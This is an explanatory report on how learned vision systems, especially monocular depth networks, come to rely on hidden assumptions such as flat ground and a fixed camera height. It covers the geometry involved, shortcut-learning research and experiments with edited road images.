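# Finding the hidden assumptions that learned vision systems depend on

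## Why depth from one image needs assumptions

A learned vision system is a program, usually a neural network, that learns to compute something from images by training on examples instead of following hand-written rules. Such systems sort photographs by content, look for disease in X-ray images and locate the vehicles ahead of a car. Training adjusts the network until its outputs match the right answers for the examples, and any regularity in the examples can help produce that match. If every car in the training images stands on a road, a car's height in the image is a good guide to its distance, and the network may come to depend on it without anyone intending or knowing this. The network will then work well for cars on the road but give a wrong distance for one hanging from a tow truck, and the wrong distance will have the same form as a right one.

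Monocular depth estimation means predicting, from a single image, the distance at every pixel. It is a good place to study hidden assumptions because the geometry is simple enough to work out on paper what a network could be relying on. It also lets robots, cars and augmented-reality software estimate depth with one ordinary camera instead of special sensors or several cameras.

### One picture, many scenes

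A pixel records the direction light came from but not how far it travelled. If everything in a scene were twice as large and twice as far from the lens, the picture would be the same. In their survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) call the task ill-posed because the image does not determine a unique answer. They distinguish metric depth, measured in metres, from relative depth, which leaves the overall scale unspecified. Relative depth is still ambiguous, because a sharp poster of a street can produce the same image as the street.

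Any method therefore has to add information that the image does not contain. Older methods, as Liu and colleagues describe them, used hand-made formulas for shading, perspective or blur that held only under restrictive conditions. Current networks instead learn from large collections of images how such cues relate to distance. Both approaches rest on assumptions, which no method can avoid, so it matters whether anybody knows which assumptions a system depends on, and whether they hold where people use it.

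A cue is a measurable property of an image that can be used to infer something else. In *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, Van Dijk and de Croon take their list of depth cues from the psychology of vision: position in the image (things on the ground appear higher up, closer to the horizon, the farther away they are); apparent size; occlusion, where a near object covers part of a far one; texture, which looks finer with distance; linear perspective, where parallel lines converge; shading, which indicates shape if the direction of the light is known; focus blur; and aerial perspective, the faded, bluish look of things kilometres away. For road scenes, they expected only position and apparent size to matter, because the images were too coarse for texture or blur to help and the distances were too short for aerial perspective.

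These cues are tendencies, and some are weak. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, counted how often two of them hold in real photographs with sensor-measured distances. Among pairs of objects whose heights in the frame differed by more than a set amount, the lower object was closer in 76.3% of cases. Among pairs that differed enough in apparent size, the larger object was closer in only 58.1%. The photographs show indoor scenes, where many objects stand on tables or hang on walls, so the height cue is probably more reliable on a road.

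### Two rules for distance

For position and apparent size, school geometry turns the cue into a number. Imagine a camera as a pinhole with an image plane behind it. The focal length $f$ is the distance from the pinhole to that plane, here in pixels. An object of true height $H$ stands at distance $Z$ and covers $h$ pixels from top to bottom. Lines from its top and bottom through the pinhole form two triangles of the same shape, one out in the world and one inside the camera, so $h/f = H/Z$. Rearranged, this gives the size rule:

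$$Z = \frac{fH}{h}$$

The other rule starts from the ground. Put the camera at height $Y$ above a flat surface. The line of sight to the horizon is level. The line of sight to the ground contact point, the place where the object meets the ground, drops by $Y$ over the distance $Z$. In the image the same drop appears as the gap between the contact point, at vertical position $y$, and the horizon, at $y_h$, counting pixels downwards. The triangles match again, $(y - y_h)/f = Y/Z$, and the ground rule follows:

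$$Z = \frac{fY}{y - y_h}$$

Each formula contains one length in metres that the image cannot supply. In the size rule, it is the object's true size, so the system must recognise the object, and objects of that kind must be fairly constant in size, as cars are. In the ground rule, it is the camera's height. The ground rule also requires flat ground, an object that touches it, and a known camera tilt, which sets the horizon. The system only has to find where the object meets the ground, not recognise it, so the rule works for a car, a cow or a fallen crate. Both rules need the correct focal length.

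*Estimating distance to an object using a sequence of images* (Stein, Ferencz and Avni, 2007), a patent application from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, describes a system that uses the ground rule, and states the system's assumptions. The formula uses the camera's measured height above the road and the horizon found by a calibration procedure, and it applies provided that the road is planar. Stein and colleagues name the main sources of error: misplacing the bottom edge of the vehicle ahead, misplacing the horizon, and roads that are not planar. Because they knew what the formula required, they could plan remedies. Lane markings help to correct the horizon, the shadow on the road helps to find the bottom edge, and the vehicle's width, smoothed over many frames, yields the range through a version of the size rule.

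A trained network has no line of code with $Y$ in it. *Vision meets Robotics*, by Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, describes KITTI, a driving dataset widely used to train and test depth networks. All of its images come from one station wagon, driven in and around Karlsruhe on five days in the autumn of 2011, with every camera 1.65 m above the road. A network can get the distances in these images right with 1.65 m built in as a constant, and no image in the set would reveal this. This is plausible because van Dijk and de Croon found that four depth networks use an object's vertical position in the image to estimate its distance.

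### A worked example

In an illustrative case, a camera with a focal length of 720 pixels is 1.65 m above the road, and an object 1.5 m tall stands 20 m away. The object's contact point lies 720 × 1.65 / 20 = 59.4 pixels below the horizon. The ground rule uses that gap to return the correct distance of 20 m. The next examples each change one thing but keep the true distance at 20 m and the original constants in both formulas.

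| What changes | Contact point below assumed horizon | Ground rule | Size rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.4 px | 20.0 m | 20.0 m |
| Object raised by 0.5 m | 41.4 px | 28.7 m | 20.0 m |
| Horizon off by 10 px, one way | 69.4 px | 17.1 m | 20.0 m |
| Horizon off by 10 px, the other way | 49.4 px | 24.0 m | 20.0 m |
| Camera raised by 0.76 m | 86.8 px | 13.7 m | 20.0 m |
| Object 1.8 m tall instead of 1.5 m | 59.4 px | 20.0 m | 16.7 m |
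| Focal length doubled | 118.8 px | 10.0 m | 10.0 m |

If the object is half a metre off the ground, the rule overestimates its distance by 43%. This percentage is the same at any range, because the rule multiplies the true distance by $Y/(Y - e)$, where $e$ is the height of the gap. As the bottom of the object rises towards the height of the camera, the estimate grows without limit. The percentage error from a misplaced horizon, however, increases with range. A 10-pixel error that turns 20 m into 17 or 24 m would turn 50 m into about 35 or 86 m. Ten pixels corresponds to a tilt of 0.8 degrees, and van Dijk and de Croon report that the horizon in ordinary KITTI images moves by about that much in either direction as the car pitches and the road slopes.

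Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM3R*, trained detectors to draw three-dimensional boxes around vehicles, using simulated images from one camera height, and tested them at other heights. With the camera raised by 0.76 m, the average precision (a standard detection score) of one detector, GUP Net, fell from 76% to 41%. Its distances were too short, as the table predicts, but by only 0.63 m on average, whereas the ground rule alone would give a distance about 6 m too short at a range of 20 m. The comparison is rough because the average covers objects at many distances, but it suggests that the detector was not simply applying the ground rule with a fixed camera height.

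The table also illustrates the idea behind most of the experiments on this subject. Raising an object leaves the size rule's estimate at 20 m but changes the ground rule's estimate to 28.7 m. A picture of a raised object is therefore a cue conflict, a test image in which two cues, or a cue and the truth, give different answers. The distance a network estimates from this picture is evidence of which cue it uses, even if nobody understands how the network works. An ordinary picture of a car on a road doesn't provide this evidence, because both rules give the same distance.

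### The same assumptions in human vision

Psychologists used this method on people long before anyone applied it to networks. James Gibson, an American psychologist, proposed in 1950 that people perceive space through the ground and other background surfaces. He assumed that objects tend to touch the ground and that vision uses this fact. *J. J. Gibson's "Ground Theory of Space Perception"* (Sedgwick, 2021) describes his demonstration. Gibson held a rectangle above a tabletop on a hidden support and had people look at it through a peephole. They saw a larger rectangle resting on the table farther back, where the lower edge of the real one lined up with the table in their view. The illusion persisted even when they knew the trick. It disappeared when they opened the other eye and moved their heads, but a network with a single image can't get these extra views.

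Later experiments found both errors of the ground rule in people judging distance indoors. *How can basic research on spatial cognition enhance the visual accessibility* (Creem-Regehr, Barhorst-Cates and colleagues, 2021) reviews studies in which people wore goggles that blurred their vision. When the blur hid the stands under the targets, people judged the targets to be farther away and larger than they were. When floor-coloured material on the far wall made the floor seem to end higher up, people judged targets on the floor to be closer. The geometry is the same as in the ground rule, with the viewer's eye height in place of the camera's.

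Shadows can override the assumption of contact or reinforce it. In *The art of the float*, Cooper, Casati and colleagues (2023) showed seven people a rendered box with and without a cast shadow. Without a shadow, people often saw the box as resting on a tiled floor, but were more likely to see it float over a cloudy texture that gave little sign of where the ground was. When the shadow touched the box, they almost never saw it float on any surface.

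The evidence on size is less settled. Van Dijk and de Croon cite an experiment in which the apparent size of cubes shifted people's distance judgements even though they did not know the cubes' true size. However, *Examining the Role of Familiarity in the Perception of Depth* reports no effect of knowing an object's usual size, at least when people saw the image only briefly. Cues can also influence people without their realising it, as the direction of the light did for several observers in *Classification images for aerial images capture visual expertise for binocular disparity*, a study of aerial photographs.

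### Hidden priors, shortcuts and silent failures

A hidden prior is a regularity in the training data that a model relies on although nobody specified it. In statistics, a prior is what one assumes before looking at the evidence. In a formula like Mobileye's, a camera height of 1.65 m is a stated assumption, which an installer can check by measuring the height and correct if necessary. In a network trained on KITTI, the same constant would be a hidden prior, and someone who mounted the network's camera on a truck would have no reason to suspect a problem.

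A shortcut is a decision rule that works on training data and similar test data but fails when conditions change. It exploits a regularity, which is the hidden prior. For example, a system can use the regularity that objects rest on the ground to estimate an object's distance from the height of its lower edge in the image. How much harm a shortcut does depends on where people use the system. Most things rest on the ground most of the time, so a car with a fixed camera on level roads might go for years without encountering an exception.

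When the exception comes, the system will probably give a wrong output that looks normal, with no warning. A depth map that places a raised object at 28.7 m looks like any other depth map. This is partly because current networks must return a single depth for each pixel, even where the scene itself is ambiguous, as *One Scene, Two Depths* (2026) points out. The output therefore doesn't show when a network has chosen between two possible answers. At 50 km/h, a car covers the missing 8.7 m in about 0.6 seconds. Stein and colleagues cite a 1992 Daimler-Benz study which estimated that half a second of extra warning would let drivers avoid about sixty per cent of rear-end collisions.

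To find hidden assumptions, researchers reason from theory about what training favours, test models on edited and rendered images, and train probes on the models' internal activations. They also look for explanations of known errors, run automated searches for new errors, and study reports from systems in use.

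## Why training adopts assumptions that test scores do not show

Developers usually check a trained model with an in-distribution test. They collect images, set some aside at random, train the model on the rest and score it on the ones set aside. This test can reveal that a network has memorised its training images, but it can't reveal that the network relies on a pattern found throughout the collection, because a random split leaves that pattern in both parts.

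### Stars and moons

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to classify the objects by their location instead of their shape, so it easily sorted new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers removed the link between shape and location, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing.

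At least three rules solve both the training pictures and the in-distribution test. A network can use shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. Nothing in the training pictures favours shape, although people assume it is what the network should learn. Only pictures for which the rules give different answers can separate them. Pixel counting fails when the objects vary in size, and the location rule fails when they move. The ground rule and the size rule pose the same problem in depth estimation.

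Network design also matters. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut, because it applies the same small filters everywhere in the image. That protection seems weak in larger networks. The four depth networks that van Dijk and de Croon tested were convolutional but still used vertical position.

### Equal scores, different models

Sometimes a shortcut improves the test score. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-cancer network that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, so a network that ignored them would have scored worse.

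Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, produced this effect on purpose, using the traces that JPEG compression leaves in an image's pixels, which people can hardly see. They assigned each class of object in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, one of 22 JPEG settings. They then recompressed the training images, varying how often the images in each class received the assigned setting. As the link between class and setting grew stronger, accuracy rose on test images with the same link, but it fell on the original test images once the link was strong. Anyone who tested the model only on images with the link would have thought it was improving.

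In other cases the score is indifferent. Training looks for a model $f$ with a small average loss on the training distribution,

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big],$$

where $X$ is an image, $Y$ the right answer and $\ell$ a penalty for the difference between $f(X)$ and $Y$. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with about the same $R$. Which one it returns then depends on choices that nobody thinks of as important.

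For example, a network that has stored KITTI's camera height and one that estimates it from each scene could get the same score on KITTI. D'Amour and colleagues describe a similar problem in epidemic forecasting. Early case counts determine how fast an infection is growing, but not the separate rates of transmission and recovery, so two forecasts can fit the early data equally well and still differ by orders of magnitude at the peak.

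To see whether this happens in practice, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. They also made 30 versions of a larger model, BiT, from one pre-trained network, varying only the random choices in the last stage of training. They then ran stress tests on both sets of models, using images that differ from the training data in a known way. One of these tests, ObjectNet, shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

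| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast strongly altered | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Brightness strongly altered | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 runs scored almost the same on ordinary images, but their scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated ones. D'Amour and colleagues found no reliable correlation between a run's score on ordinary images and its score on altered ones, so picking the best run on the ordinary test would not have helped. All 50 runs did badly on pixelated images, and their average score fell by 56 points, far more than the runs differed from one another. Underspecification explains why runs with different seeds differed, but the weakness they share must come from something else, such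 as the data or the design of the network.

The same researchers trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, again changing only random choices. The versions behaved alike on images from the four types of camera in the training data but differed on images from a fifth type. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) concludes that, because the random seed alone can change a score, showing that one medical imaging model is better than another takes more evidence than researchers usually demand.

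The gaps can be much larger when models differ in more than the seed. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models that classify a picture by matching it to short captions. In one test, the models had to tell city cars from country cars when the background, and an object beside the car such as a cow or a traffic light, could suggest the wrong answer. A SigLIP model with 83.1% on ImageNet got 86.4% right on its worst combination of car, background and object. A ViT-bigG model with 83.0% on ImageNet got 31.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Models with nearly equal ImageNet scores can therefore differ widely on this test, although we can't tell from this comparison whether design or training data mattered, because the two models differ in both.

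Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Horizontal Prior*, found that a depth-estimation network can depend on a level horizon without this showing in its scores on upright images. Most people hold a camera level, so most training photographs have a level horizon. The researchers compared an ordinary depth network with one also trained on rotated images and extra geometric tasks. On upright test images, both placed 92.0% of pixels within 25% of the correct depth, after a correction for overall scale. When the images were rotated by random angles of up to 90 degrees, the ordinary network fell to 87.3% and the other to 91.3%. Accuracy generally declined as the rotation grew but recovered near 90 degrees. Tang and colleagues attribute the recovery to phone photographs that nobody had turned upright, which would mean that the errors reflect how people take photographs quite closely.

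### Why some cues win

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a cue to explain why a network learns one rule and not another when several fit the data. A cue's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the right label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

They generated artificial data in which they could set each property independently. Every example has a label $y$, either $+1$ or $-1$, and two hidden numbers: a core cue $z_c$ and a shortcut cue $z_s$. Each number comes from a bell curve centred on $y\mu$, with its own value of $\mu$, so its sign usually matches the label. The predictivity of cue $i$ is the probability of a match,

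$$\rho_i = \Pr\big(y = \mathrm{sign}(z_i)\big),$$

and a larger $\mu_i$ makes it higher. The network never receives the two numbers directly. It receives a list of 100 values,

$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c,$$

in which $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions and the factors $\alpha$ make a cue louder or quieter. The ratio $\alpha_s/\alpha_c$ sets the relative availability of the shortcut. Turning up $\alpha_s$ adds no information about the label.

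Some use of the shortcut is reasonable because it carries information. Hermann and colleagues therefore calculated how much the best possible classifier would rely on it and counted only reliance beyond that amount as shortcut bias. When both cues were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they relied on it even though it was less predictive than the core cue. Deeper networks had a larger bias, while networks without the usual nonlinear steps between layers had little.

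The mathematics gives a compact version of this result. For a very wide two-layer network with a common nonlinearity, ReLU, Hermann and colleagues derive that cue 1 has more influence than cue 2 when

$$a_1\mu_1 > a_2\mu_2,$$

where $a$ stands for availability. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to $\mu = 1.28$ and one of 85% to $\mu = 1.04$. As a rough illustration, the weaker cue would come out ahead once it was about 1.24 times as available as the stronger one. The derivation relies on several approximations, including tightly clustered data, and it gives the direction of the bias without its practical size.

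In images, a cue can be more available simply because it covers more area. The researchers drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two cues, and a standard network relied too heavily on the larger object even when it was less predictive. They then used Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds in front of water or land. As the background predicted the type of bird better in training, accuracy on mismatched images fell further than it would have for the best possible classifier. From this they inferred that backgrounds are more available than birds. That inference alone would be circular, because availability is supposed to explain excess reliance. But they also shrank the background or removed its colour, and accuracy on mismatched images rose. Textures also cover many pixels, which may be one reason classifiers often rely on them, though how often depends on the test.

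The ground rule should be more available to a depth network than the size rule, because it doesn't require recognising the object. This is a guess, since none of these experiments tested depth networks, but it fits van Dijk and de Croon's finding.

### What the tangent kernel adds

A neural tangent kernel is a function of two inputs that measures how much a small training step on one of them changes the network's output on the other. In an extremely wide network it stays nearly constant during training, so the course of training can be worked out exactly. The error splits into separate patterns, the kernel's eigenfunctions, and each pattern shrinks at its own rate:

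$$\text{error}_i(t) = e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\,\text{error}_i(0).$$

Here $t$ is training time, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda_i$ is the pattern's eigenvalue. When the error on one pattern has fallen to 1% of its initial value, a pattern with a tenth of the eigenvalue still has 63% of its initial error.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, used this to study data in which most examples share a shortcut and a few contradict it. They treated the examples as clusters and showed, for a linear network, that larger clusters produce larger eigenvalues. The network therefore learns the shortcut first. One might hope that longer training would even things out, but they showed that it doesn't. In the simplest case, where the cluster centres lie at right angles to each other at distance 1 from the origin, the final weight of the direction towards cluster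 $k$ has the size

$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data and $\sigma^2$ is the spread within clusters. Take a cluster with 95% of the examples and another with 5%. If the spread is 0.1, the weights are 0.90 and 0.33, so the common cluster has 2.7 times the influence. If the spread is 0.001, they are 1.00 and 0.98, and the imbalance almost disappears.

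Hermann and colleagues prove that a linear network has no availability bias, yet Lim and colleagues find shortcuts in linear networks. Their different assumptions help explain this apparent contradiction. Hermann and colleagues assume very little spread within clusters, and the imbalance in Lim and colleagues' formula also vanishes in that case. Real images of the same kind vary a great deal, so Lim and colleagues' assumption seems closer to practice.

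Lim and colleagues also tested an earlier explanation, that shortcuts arise because training tends to push the classes as far apart as possible. They showed that a shortcut can still dominate the solution when this tendency is strongly penalized, so the tendency can't be the only cause. Their proofs cover linear networks, and the result on learning speed also assumes infinite width. In experiments with ResNet-18, a nonlinear network, the shortcut labels again lined up better with the top eigenfunctions than the true labels did.

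### How exceptions escape a test set

Suppose an assumption fails in one image in 10,000. If a test set is a random sample of $n$ images, the chance that it contains no such image is $(1 - 1/10{,}000)^n$. NYU Depth V2, a standard collection of indoor scenes, has 654 test images, so the chance that none of them violates the assumption is $0.9999^{654}$, or about 94%.

The chance of finding an exception rises only slowly as a test gets larger. *What the Averages Hide* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) evaluated recent depth models on seven collections, including NYU Depth V2, with 4,406 images in total. The table gives the chance of finding no exception in one of these collections, in all seven, and in a hypothetical test of 30,000 images.

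| How often the assumption breaks | 654 images | 4,406 images | 30,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 52% | 1% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94% | 64% | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 96% | 74% |

The chances of a miss are probably higher than calculated, because the calculation assumes that the images are independent. The 771 images from DIODE, another of the seven collections, come from only six scenes. At 30 frames a second, a camera in use takes 10,000 images in under six minutes, although exceptions would tend to appear in runs of similar frames.

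The same arithmetic applies to training. *Plausible Is Not Proven* (2026) gives the official split of NYU Depth V2 as 795 training and 654 test images. If one image in 10,000 is an exception to an assumption, there is an 87% chance that neither set contains an exception. The network could then adopt the assumption without being penalized in training, and the test would not reveal it.

Current models train on far more images, so their training data will include some exceptions, but these have little effect on the average error. If the ground rule's 43% error for a raised object occurred in one image in 10,000, it would add at most 0.0043 percentage points to the average. A network can also fit the exceptions one by one and keep the rule. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, found signs of this in fully trained networks. The loss no longer separated exceptions from ordinary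 examples, but the same disturbance to the input changed the network's answers far more often for exceptions than for ordinary examples. When Kumar used this difference in sensitivity to rebalance the training data, accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds rose from 57.3% to 80.8%.

A test set can contain exceptions without anyone noticing them. Jiang and colleagues count an image as a failure if fewer than half of its pixels have a depth within 25% of the truth. A recent model, MoGe-3, has almost the same average accuracy on the driving images of KITTI (0.926) as on ETH3D, another of the collections (0.927). But it fails on 0.3% of the KITTI images (about 2) and 5.5% of the ETH3D images (about 25). Even common exceptions can go unnoticed. In Zou and Marttinen's indoor photographs, a model that always called the lower object closer would be right for about three in four of the pairs they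 counted, and that score could be mistaken for some understanding of space.

Researchers can know which exception to look for and still have too few examples of it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares methods for correcting known shortcuts. When minority groups were small, scores on the validation data, which researchers use to choose a model's settings, were well above the final test scores. In one case, the validation scores led to the choice of a worse model.

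### What theory leaves unnamed

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, prove that a shortcut feature must exist whenever a fully reliable feature exists and a classifier gets some answers right and some wrong. But their definition of a feature covers any property of the input that takes as many values as there are classes. In most cases the classifier's own output would qualify as the shortcut, so the theorem can hold without identifying what in the image misled the classifier.

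Someone has to supply the cues for the more detailed theories. Hermann and colleagues built their cues into the data. Lim and colleagues can measure how available a proposed shortcut is, but for their real datasets they had to find the shortcuts by looking through the network's predictions. They also report that their measure might miss some shortcuts when a stronger shortcut dominates the true label. The JPEG traces show the risk of listing candidates by intuition, since few people would think to include a cue they can't see. Vertical position in a road scene is easier to identify and test, because geometry suggests it and an experimenter can move a car up or down in the picture and see whether the estimated distance changes.

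## Edited road images: what four depth networks measured

Van Dijk and de Croon, who work on small drones at Delft University of Technology, ran this test in 2019. They wanted to know whether a drone could judge distances with one camera. Van Dijk (2024) recounts in his dissertation, *Visual Navigation for Tiny Drones*, that the depth network MonoDepth did well on KITTI's road scenes but badly on a photograph of the Delft campus. In that photograph, it mistook a road for a nearby obstacle and placed a high-rise building closer than the trees in front of it.

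Many papers reported how accurately depth networks estimate distance, but van Dijk and de Croon found none that examined how the networks do it. Researchers could already visualise which patterns individual neurons respond to. Van Dijk and de Croon thought a collection of these patterns would not explain the behaviour of a whole network, so they used a method from psychology, changing the image and measuring the network's response.

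### First trials on single pictures

Van Dijk hypothesised that MonoDepth assumes flat ground ahead, identifies the sky by its colour, and estimates an obstacle's distance from its apparent size or vertical position. To test the flat-ground assumption, he gave the network a blank white image. The depth map was mostly meaningless, with a hint of ground. When he drew one thin horizontal line across the image, the depth map showed a floor below the line and a sky above it. He also turned a street photograph upside down. The depth map still showed the lower half as closer, although that half now contained trees and sky and the road was at the top.

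The hypothesis about the sky had less support. Painting the sky blue made no visible difference, and painting it black or red increased its estimated distance somewhat, so the network can't rely on colour alone. For obstacles, the network estimated different distances for two black rectangles of the same size when they were at different heights in the image.

Each trial used only one or a few pictures, and one trial was misleading. When van Dijk tilted a photograph, the depth map kept the road roughly level and the tree trunks upright, which suggested that MonoDepth did not register the tilt at all. A later test on 189 images showed that the network registers part of the tilt.

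### Moving and resizing a pasted car

The full study covered four networks trained in different ways. In *Unsupervised Monocular Depth Estimation with Left-Right Consistency*, Godard, Mac Aodha and Brostow (2016) trained MonoDepth on pairs of pictures from two side-by-side cameras, without any measured distances. The network receives one picture of a pair and outputs the disparity, which is how far each pixel shifts sideways between the two. Training rewards shifts that reproduce the other picture. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones, so disparity can be converted into depth. SfMLearner and LKVOLearner learned from video, and Semodepth learned from both measured depths and camera pairs. None of these training methods specifies which cue a network should use.

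To make test images, van Dijk and de Croon cut objects, mostly cars, out of KITTI images and noted each object's position and orientation, for example one lane to the left and facing the camera. They then marked free stretches of road in other KITTI images and pasted the objects into matching places to keep the scenes plausible.

A pasted car has no true distance, so they worked with relative distance. The car's original size and position counted as 1.0, and they increased the distance in steps of 0.1 up to 3.0. At relative distance $r$, the car's height $h$ in the image and the gap between its contact point and the horizon should both shrink by the factor $r$:

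$$h' = \frac{h}{r}, \qquad y' - y_h = \frac{y - y_h}{r}.$$

In the control images, van Dijk and de Croon changed both the car's position and its size. In a second set they moved the car without resizing it, and in a third they resized it but kept the point where it touched the road in place. They then averaged the estimated depth over a flat patch on the front or rear of the car. They didn't use the whole car because a network's estimate of the car's length could depend on its apparent size even if the estimate of its distance does not.

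The table applies the largest change, $r = 3$, to the earlier worked example, a car 1.5 m tall at 20 m. The pixel values and the results of the two rules are calculated, and the last column shows what the four networks did in the experiment.

| What changes | Contact point below horizon | Height in image | Ground rule | Size rule | Networks' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.4 px | 54 px | 20 m | 20 m | starting point |
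| Position and size | 19.8 px | 18 px | 60 m | 60 m | about right, but LKVOLearner too far |
| Position only | 19.8 px | 54 px | 60 m | 20 m | roughly follow the ground rule |
| Size only | 59.4 px | 18 px | 20 m | 60 m | no change |

When only the car's size changed, none of the four networks' distance estimates changed, even when the car had shrunk to a third of its height. All four still estimated the distance roughly when only the car's position changed. These results, from 1,862 combinations of object and scene, are the main evidence that the networks depend on vertical position.

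Van Dijk and de Croon write that the networks "ignore" apparent size, which is slightly too strong. When the car moved without shrinking, MonoDepth's estimates became more scattered than in the control images, and the averages drifted. A compromise between the position and size rules would give distances that are too short, because the car is too large for its position. Only Semodepth underestimated the distance, while the other three networks overestimated it. An oversized car therefore disturbs the estimate without pulling it consistently towards the size rule.

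The size-only result is also not necessarily an error. A small car low in the picture could be a car half a metre tall, standing on the road 20 m away. An ordinary car at 60 m would have to be 3.3 m below the level of the road to appear there. In *How deep neural networks see distances in a single image*, TU Delft's account of the work, van Dijk says the team realised only late in the research that they too saw a shrunken car low in the image as close by, like a remote-controlled toy. The experiment is good evidence of which cue the networks use, but it does not show that a better system would have answered differently.

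### Where the networks put the horizon

A network that uses the ground rule could find the horizon in each picture or use a fixed value learned in training. To see which MonoDepth does, van Dijk and de Croon worked out where the horizon would have to be for its depth maps to be correct.

Geometry makes this possible. If two cameras are a distance $b$ apart, disparity is $d = bf/Z$. Putting the ground rule into this formula gives, for a point on a flat road,

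$$d = \frac{b\,(y - y_h)}{Y}.$$

The road's disparity therefore falls linearly up the image and reaches zero at the horizon. Van Dijk and de Croon fitted a line to the road's disparity in each depth map, extended it to zero to estimate the horizon, and compared that estimate with the true horizon obtained from KITTI's laser scanner.

A graph of estimated against true horizon would have a slope of 1 if the network followed the horizon fully, and 0 if it used a constant. Over 1,892 unedited KITTI images, the slope was 0.60, so a 10-pixel movement of the real horizon appeared on average as a 6-pixel movement in the depth map. The correlation was only 0.50, and the true horizon varied little. Errors in the laser-based horizon could also have lowered the slope.

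A second experiment removed that doubt because it didn't rely on the laser data. Van Dijk and de Croon cropped each of 194 images at seven heights, up to 30 pixels above or below the centre, which approximates a tilt of two to three degrees. Each crop shifts the horizon by a known amount relative to the central crop, which served as the reference. All four networks responded to the shift but underestimated it. In an earlier version of the study, Van Dijk and de Croon report a slope of 0.71 for MonoDepth, with a correlation of 0.92. They also cut out regions rotated by up to 10 degrees to imitate a camera leaning sideways. The road in all four networks' depth maps tilted in response, but less than it should have.

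Suppose a network uses the ground rule and corrects for 60% of any tilt. An ordinary 10-pixel movement of the horizon then leaves 4 pixels uncorrected. The network would estimate the distance to an object at 20 m as about 19 or 21 m, and to one at 50 m as about 43 or 60 m. Both estimates are much more accurate than with no correction, but the error at long range is still large.

When Van Dijk and de Croon cropped the image higher or lower, the disparities of obstacles changed, which confirmed that tilt affects obstacles as well as the road. According to their conference poster, this test covers only MonoDepth and Semodepth because the other two networks give depth only up to an unknown scale. Cropping doesn't change an object's distance from the visible horizon, so they took the result as a sign that the networks use the object's position in the image instead. But a network that measures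 from the horizon would show the same kind of change if it only partly corrected its estimate of where the horizon is, so the test is stronger evidence that the error exists than of what causes it.

None of these tests varied the camera's height, but van Dijk still concluded from them that MonoDepth, as trained on KITTI, could not simply be transferred to a drone, which pitches and rolls far more than a car.

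### The fridge that became road

The ground rule should work for unfamiliar objects too, so van Dijk and de Croon pasted a white fridge and a dog onto the road. MonoDepth missed both objects and output the depth of flat road in their place. For a car or a drone, missing an object without warning would be worse than misjudging its distance. Van Dijk and de Croon then ran further tests, on MonoDepth alone, to find out what a pasted car had that the fridge and the dog lacked.

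They began with colour and texture, by altering whole KITTI images and scoring the depth maps against the true depths.

| Images | Average error, as share of true distance | Pixels within 25% of true depth |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 12.4% | 84.1% |
| Greyscale | 13.0% | 83.1% |
| False colours, brightness kept | 12.8% | 81.6% |
| Each object one unrealistic flat colour | 19.2% | 71.4% |
| Each object the average colour of its class | 24.4% | 69.1% |

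Changing the colours had little effect as long as the pattern of light and dark remained. Flat colours reduced accuracy much more, and realistic flat colours reduced it more than unrealistic ones. Van Dijk and de Croon suggest that contrast between neighbouring regions matters more than correct colour, because unrealistic colours make objects easier to tell apart. Filling the road with a single colour probably also removes the shadows on it, so the fall in accuracy can't be attributed to the loss of texture alone.

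An object's shape mattered little. MonoDepth detected two pasted triangles, one with the texture of a car and one plain black, and seemed to base their distances on their lowest points. When van Dijk and de Croon removed the interior of a car and left its outline, the depth map still showed an almost complete car. Removing only the bottom edge made the sides of the car appear as two thin, separate objects.

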